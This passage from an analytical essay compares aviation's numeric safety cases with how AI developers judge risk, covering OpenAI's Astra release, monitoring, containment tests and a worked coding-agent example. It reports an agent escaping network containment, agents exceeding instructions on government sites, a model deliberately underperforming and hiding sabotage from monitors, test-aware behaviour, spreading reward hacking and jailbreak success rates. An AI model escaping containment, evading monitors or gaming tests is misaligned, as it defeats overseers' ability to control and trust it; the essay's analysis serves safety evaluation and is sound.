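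The released product also scans conversations with classifiers and places stricter limits on suspicious accounts. If these measures stopped half of the 8.5% that the model doesn't refuse, 4.25% would get through. The combined safeguards would then meet the requirement to stop 95% of criminal groups in the earlier invented cyberattack example, though the model's 91.5% refusal rate alone would not. Without such a requirement, there is no standard for judging whether 91.5% is high enough.

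The second test was based on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. Astra never did, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give the number of tests. By the zero-failure bound, 100 tests would put the attack rate below 3% with 95% confidence, and 1,000 would put it below 0.3%.

Either figure would apply to real use only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the detailed safety document for the release, has a section on "metagaming", which is when a model recognises a test and adjusts its behaviour.

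The drop in flags is harder to interpret because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without monitors noticing and sometimes hide sabotage from them. If the flags depended on that reasoning, their number could have halved because Astra misbehaved half as often or because monitors missed more of its misbehaviour. The test with nearby systems is better evidence on this point because it counts actions. OpenAI disclosed the decline in monitorability but did not set a minimum level for release.

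At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also tested Astra's alignment before the release. They supplied evidence, but OpenAI made the decision.

OpenAI released a restricted version of Astra. *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Franzen, 2026) describes a model that can operate browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as a person does. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the model would help with defensive security tasks such as reviewing code, but not with creating exploits. OpenAI planned to give vetted users more access later.

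OpenAI expected the launch safeguards to cause more friction than it wanted in the long run, including interruptions to legitimate work, and said it would keep adjusting them. It did not say what evidence would justify loosening them. The FAA also told airlines in 1977 to expect closer spacing between aircraft, but the change depended on numeric limits that could be checked with radar.

### The September pause

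On 20 September, 17 days after the release, an agent in another training run reached the internet through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot service. OpenAI had intended the agent to search only a stored copy of the web.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's incident report, which said the safety case assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the "kill switch failed".

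A written safety case lets people see which assumption was wrong. But OpenAI had restarted its largest training run only 23 days earlier, partly because it had isolated its research systems more strictly. The incident suggests that it had been too confident in that isolation.

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the wider pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed a review of other incidents. Over the summer, its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites.

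OpenAI told Condon that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The incident report was more specific, stating that the company had to confirm that it had closed the gap and then carry out more red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to look for other weaknesses. Outsiders could therefore know what work OpenAI had promised, but the report set no pass mark for the tests. Training resumed on 1 October.

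A pass mark would have to reflect how often agents get a chance to escape. If testers made 300 independent escape attempts and all failed, the 95% upper limit would be 1% per attempt. In a training run with a million tasks, each with an opportunity to escape, that limit could still mean about 10,000 escapes. To support a limit of one escape per million tasks, testers would need about three million attempts without an escape.

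Automated testers might manage that, and OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment continually. But a more capable model may find a way out that earlier models missed, so old tests are weaker evidence about new models.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to work towards. It acknowledges that these cases are difficult to make "as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power", because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

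AI models are unpredictable, which is a good reason to expect worse risk estimates for AI than for aviation. An airliner that crossed the Atlantic in 1968 made much the same kinds of errors the next year, so past track errors were a useful guide to future ones. But aviation's rigour also comes from having a target, and a company can state how much risk it would accept even if its models are unpredictable.

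OpenAI's guidelines concentrate on safeguards and on who reviews them. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on a Chinese financial news site, sets out the review process:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses and assesses the risk independently. The training team has to respond.
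3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice president of research. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Once training is under way, it stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. If a new problem undermines the safety case, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing every affected run.

Individual vetoes are stricter than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the reviewers work for the same company and read the same safety case, so they may well make the same mistake. The dissenting report helps guard against this by giving them an opposing argument.

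The guidelines also make the leaders in charge of a run directly responsible for its safety case and include safety in their performance reviews. The board's safety committee can inspect the case, and auditors must have enough access to check it. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them, so they don't show how it made the August decisions.

Outside assessors may eventually provide a more independent check. On 22 September OpenAI published the areas it wanted them to examine and the principles they should follow. One principle is that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for security flaws that attackers could exploit, but the public could learn of a problem only after the company has decided to continue.

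### What the 35-second halt time measures

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from training to public release, with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. Work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

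The 35-second halt starts only when a person or an automatic system orders it. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to show it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. The halt itself could therefore account for about 1% of the total delay. An automatic stop removes most of the wait, but only for problems the system recognises.

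Aviation planners also limit response times. They can convert a delay into the distance an aircraft might stray, and then into collision risk. To use the 35 seconds in the same way, OpenAI would have to estimate how often models start doing something dangerous and how much harm they could cause before the halt.

OpenAI has also reported that in August, monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. This shows that the company was committing substantial resources to a safeguard, but not whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

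### Capability tests and the released product

Besides running benchmarks, OpenAI had experts test Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. The model found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

These results support the Critical rating, but they do not measure the risk of the product that most people can use. For example, OpenAI's results on the benchmark of recent flaws are for the wider access it planned to offer defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue, not for the default version.

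The risk from the released product also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often the safeguards stop them, and how well defenders respond. Suppose every attacker with unrestricted access would succeed against an undefended network, and defenders stop half of the attackers who get past the safeguards. Then 2.5% of attackers would succeed if the safeguards stopped 95% of them, and 25% would succeed if the safeguards stopped half. A test that measures only the model's ability cannot show which rate to expect.

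Capability tests give more information about what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. They also make the comparison between Astra and Sol less reassuring. Astra let through about a fifth as many forbidden requests as Sol, so the total harm from such requests would fall only if each successful one did less than about five times as much damage as one did with Sol. For attacks on well-protected systems, Astra's greater ability could easily outweigh its better refusal rate. For simpler attacks that Sol could already perform, the better refusal rate probably matters more.

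### Was judgement good enough?

OpenAI had good reasons to act without a numeric estimate. SaferAI's expert process took weeks or months for a single scenario, and its results for the best AI of 2025 covered a 200-fold range. An estimate OpenAI made during a two-week pause would probably have been worse. By using judgement, OpenAI could also react to warning signs that had no set limit, much as California did when Waymo's cars drove into construction zones.

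Delay also has disadvantages, because Astra can help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and rivals may soon have similar models. eWeek quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the urgency of preparing for the same developments outside the company, and notes that Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also argued that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors.

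Critics see that competition as a reason to distrust the company's judgement. In early August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) asked whether AI companies would slow down against their financial interests. After the August announcement, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping, and that the industry had settled on the milder word "pacing". The US government also applied little pressure to slow down. Condon reports that President Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

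The critics have a strong argument about how OpenAI set its conditions. The company wrote much of the standard during the pauses, judged its own compliance and had a commercial interest in passing. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the safeguards met a demanding standard or the company just accepted the safeguards it had. In the 1980 dispute over aircraft spacing, the FAA could object to a change in how errors were counted because the limit and the test were already on record.

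Time pressure explains why OpenAI had no reliable estimate of catastrophic risk, but it could still have published simpler pass marks before testing. These could have included a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the safeguards, a number of containment tests without an escape, and a minimum level of monitorability. OpenAI would have had to choose these numbers largely by judgement, as controllers and pilots once did with three-mile radar separation, but outsiders could then have seen whether Astra passed. OpenAI's 30 November proposal for limits shared by all developers would make monitorability the first check, but it does not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass.

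## What the cases share and where AI departs from aviation

The table breaks each of the nine cases into the parts of a numeric safety case. The last column shows how safety would be restored if the change went wrong.

| Case | Margin | Unit | Target | Model | Validation data | Decision rule | Monitoring | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic landing | Pilot lands by hand | Landing | 1 failure in 10 million | Failure rates of parts | Tests of parts | Predicted rate within target | Pilot in the cockpit | Pilot takes over |
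| 90 nm spacing | 120 nm spacing | Flight hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents | Reich | Radar tracks | Estimate within target (failed) | Radar | Not needed |
| 60 nm spacing | 120 nm spacing | Flight hour | 2 × 10⁻⁸ accidents | Reich | Radar counts of strays | Sequential test, 5% error rates | Radar | Wider spacing |
| Vertical separation | 2,000 feet | Flight hour | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ technical, 5 × 10⁻⁹ overall | Reich, with height errors | Height checks, incident reports | Estimates against both targets | Yearly risk estimate | Operator loses approval |
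| Breast screening | Second radiologist | Woman screened | At most 20% more interval cancers | None | Randomised trial | Whole interval below 1.20 | Patient outcomes | Second radiologist returns |
| Driverless cars | Safety driver | Mile | No fixed rate | None | Crash counts | Judgement | Crash reports | Safety driver returns |
| Proposed risk limits | Safeguards on dangerous abilities | Year | Example: 1% chance of $500 million in damage | Expert estimates | Capability tests | Stop if above the limit | Capability tests | Stronger safeguards or a halt |
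| Misuse models | None included | Year | None | Chain of attack steps | Past ransom totals | None | None | None |
| OpenAI in 2026 | Pauses, limits on access | None | "Sufficiently minimize" risk | None | Comparison with older model | Company's judgement | Automatic alerts | New pause |

Breast screening and driverless cars did not need a risk model. The aviation cases did, but engineers or radar operators could measure its inputs. The cases in the last three rows of the table have neither a count of the harm nor a model that anyone has checked against such a count. Breast screening is also the only AI decision in the table with a numeric limit on harm that someone set before seeing the data.

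Loosened restrictions can be easier to restore for AI than for aviation. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways six days after they drove into a construction zone, while North Atlantic airspace has missed its overall vertical risk target for four years without returning to 2,000-foot separation. But restrictions can be restored quickly only while the developer or operator controls the system, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded its weights.

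### Accidents of limited size and errors that instruments can see

A mid-air collision destroys two aircraft, and no collision could be thousands of times worse than another, so planners could express the danger as a simple rate. The harm from a missed cancer is limited in the same way. This is nearly true of a car crash too, although one software fault could affect a whole fleet. The worst a coding agent could do depends on what it can access. If it can delete files in only one project folder, the worst case is easy to describe, but an agent with the password to a company's main database could do far more damage. The harm from an AI system helping with a biological weapon has no obvious upper limit.

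Aviation also had precursors, such as track errors, that instruments could measure. For language models, developers often have to use another model to classify answers as deceptive or dangerous, and its classifications can be wrong. The best AI precursors are events that software can record without interpreting them, such as a car entering a closed lane or an agent connecting to a forbidden address.

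### Failures that happen together

The collision model assumed that one aircraft's errors were independent of its neighbour's. But copies of one AI model share all its weaknesses, and even different models have many in common.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment on human programmers. Coding agents running models from several companies wrote 48 usable versions of the same missile-defence program, and the researchers tested every version on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

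Letting three versions vote still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. If failures had been independent, the average for a group would have been less than one.

Using models from different companies gives less protection than it would if their errors were independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three companies' models answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that errors become more alike as models improve, and that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. These findings are a problem for any plan to replace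 a human check with an AI reviewer.

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents that saw the rejected work cheated anyway. The effect varied by model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

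A failure rate measured on single agents is weak evidence of how often the same model will fail in a team. Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for one agent working on unrelated tasks, but it is a poor assumption wherever one AI system checks another, unless someone measures the failures of the whole arrangement, as the Swedish breast screening trial did.

### Models that change

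One measurement of an aircraft's altimeter error stays useful for a long time, but developers replace language models every few months and adjust them in between.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models. It found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than it did between that model and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the models' standing instructions may have caused part of the variation, but a safety case has to cover those changes too.

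The assumption of a stable fleet holds for a screening program locked to one version. It also holds for a coding agent if the firm keeps the model version, instructions and tools the same, and tests again whenever any of them changes. It is weaker for driverless cars, whose software changes often, and weakest for a general chatbot, because its users keep finding new uses for it.

### People who try to cause the failure

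Airline crews were not trying to collide. Someone who wants dangerous help from a model can choose the question, reword it and ask again.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when asked 10,000 times. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could matter even more. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% after rewording.

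An average failure rate over ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of what a determined attacker would get. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and note that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The assumption that there is no adversary is sound for breast screening and mostly sound for driverless cars. For a coding agent, it is sound only when the agent works on trusted material, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

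### Models that recognise a test

A crew approaching Ireland could not undo hours of poor navigation before radar measured the result. But an AI model may behave better when it detects a test, and most tests are easy to detect. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

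A model's written answers don't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models and found that the internal activity of each one distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test.

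Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes work at OpenAI, Apollo Research and Anthropic in which suppressing this awareness made a model misbehave more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings can be true, because a model may mention a test without acting on it. Test awareness is a serious enough problem that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one frontier model.

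Developers can avoid most of this difficulty by counting what a model does in ordinary work, as the radars did with aircraft. This works for events like file deletions and lane changes, but not for those too dangerous to allow even once.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Three recent methods estimate how often a language model will fail in ways too rare for an ordinary test to show.

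Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often misbehaviour appeared in the new answers, then compared that rate with the rate after release. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

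The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors arose because the replay did not match the real software closely enough, and engineers can make the match closer. Overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that rates would not change, although they were better for most of the rates that did change.

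Replaying a set of conversations is also unlikely to reveal failures that occur, on average, much less than once in that many conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

**Sampling from an unsafe copy.** Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the alteration. If p(x) is the original model's probability of giving answer x, q(x) is the altered model's probability, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimated rate from k answers is

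r ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(x) p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would probably find no harmful answers. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tried it only on single answers from models that don't reason before they reply.

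Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer. They fitted a line to the ten most dangerous questions and extended it to predict how likely the worst question in a much larger set would be to produce one. The line relates the logarithm of the number of questions to −ln(−ln p), where p is the probability of a harmful answer.

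For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the line implies another one-third reduction with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst question in 10,000 would then have p = 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 would have p of about 1 in 60.

These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000. Some misses were large enough to bring the average error in one main experiment to about 50-fold. Forecasts were too low about a third of the time. The method assumes that future questions resemble the test questions and that attackers do not adapt, so it is least reliable for deliberate misuse.

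Like the Reich model, all three methods depend on the tails of probability distributions. They are accurate enough to reject an AI model whose forecast risk is a hundred times the limit, but seldom accurate enough to approve one whose forecast risk is only slightly below it.

### A worked example: file deletions by a coding agent

Approval prompts for coding agents are a margin that companies have begun to remove. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of prompts and that automatic checking is now the default on several plans. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic placed a dangerous command among routine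 ones. People caught it 13.6% of the time, and the automatic check caught it 89% of the time. Paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files, but a margin this weak is a good candidate for removal.

Suppose a firm wants to let its agent delete files in a project folder without asking for approval. The agent may read only the customer's own files, which removes most opportunities for someone to plant instructions in what it reads. All the numbers below are invented.

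1. **Unit.** The firm counts risk per deletion command, because its software already logs these. Its agents run 100 million of them a year.
2. **Harm.** The harm is the permanent loss of a customer's file that the customer wanted to keep.
3. **Target.** With approval prompts, the firm has had two such losses per million commands. Like the British regulators, it divides the past rate by ten, which gives a target of two per 10 million, or 20 losses a year.
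4. **Budget.** Half of the target goes to the agent's own mistakes. The other half covers unclear requests from users and any planted instructions that still get through. The agent's share is therefore one loss per 10 million commands.
5. **Precursor.** The firm counts wrong deletions, including those it can reverse from a backup. By trying to restore a sample of deleted files, it finds that backups fail one time in ten. The agent may therefore make at most one wrong deletion per million commands.

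The test can use the same Poisson calculation as the 60 nm spacing, which needed about 16 expected events at the limit.

| Limit per command | Commands to observe | Time at 100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 16 million | 2 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 160 million | 19 months |
| 1 in 1 billion | 16 billion | 160 years |

Using the precursor shortens the test from 19 months to two. The firm can run the test with the prompts still on by counting every wrong deletion the agent proposes, whether or not the user approves it. The agent passes if it proposes 22 or fewer in 16 million commands.

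Two complications could make the test longer. If the firm's checks detect only half of all wrong deletions, the firm has to halve the limit on detected ones, and the test needs 32 million commands instead of 16 million. The firm can estimate this detection rate by planting wrong deletions in copies of real projects. Wrong deletions may also come in groups, for instance when many customers use the same faulty template. If they came in groups of ten, 16 million commands with wrong deletions at the limit would contain fewer than two independent groups, and the firm would need about 160 million commands.

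The firm keeps counting wrong deletions after it removes the prompts. An agent exactly at the limit would make about eight in an average month. The firm could require approval again after any month with 14 or more. With an agent at the limit, that rule would give a false alarm about once in 22 months, and if the rate doubled, it would detect the change within a month 78% of the time. If a permanent loss has a new cause, the firm should restore approval for similar commands without waiting for the monthly count.

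Restored prompts are useful only if people read them, so there should be few. Cursor, another coding tool, reports that its automatic reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that only about 7% of chats are interrupted. In Claude Code, an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions eventually triggers a prompt to the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Besides requiring approval, the firm could allow fewer kinds of deletion, check more deletions or run fewer agents. The FAA listed similar options for airspace that misses its target: stricter navigation limits, more surveillance and less traffic.

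Each new model version would need a new test, and prompts would return until it passed. The firm could save time by first replaying old tasks with the new model. Williams and colleagues tried this with coding agents, using another model to imitate the files and network services the agent would have encountered. With enough supporting data, a GPT-5.4 judge could no longer tell the simulated runs from real ones. A replay could identify a bad version early, but two months of real commands would still be stronger evidence.

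### The same steps for a catastrophic misuse

Suppose a regulator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a company's chatbot helps someone kill a thousand people, and the company wants to loosen its filter on questions about pathogens. Choosing the harm, the unit and the target is no harder than before, although it is far more controversial.

The first difficulty is testing, because at that rate it would take 160,000 years to reach an expected total of 16 attacks. The company therefore needs to measure a precursor instead. The natural choice is a bypass, in which a user gets forbidden information despite the filter. The company can count the bypasses it detects and use skilled testers to estimate how many it misses.

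To turn the target into a limit on bypasses, the company also has to know how often a bypass leads to an attack. If one bypass in a million does, the company may allow 100 bypasses a year. If one in a billion does, it may allow 100,000. The coding firm could measure the equivalent rate by restoring files from backups. But no acceptable experiment would show how many people with dangerous information go on to kill, and the few historical attacks happened without such a model.

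Even the right average would not be enough, because some bypasses are more dangerous than others. A single bypass by a trained group with a laboratory could do more harm than 10,000 by curious students. A more capable model would also give more useful help with each bypass, so the limit would have to change with every release by an amount nobody can measure.

Monitoring the looser filter and reversing the decision fail for a related reason. An attack may take years to prepare, and during that time the company's records would look the same as if the looser filter were safe. Restoring the stricter filter would stop new users from getting the information but would not take it away from those who already have it.
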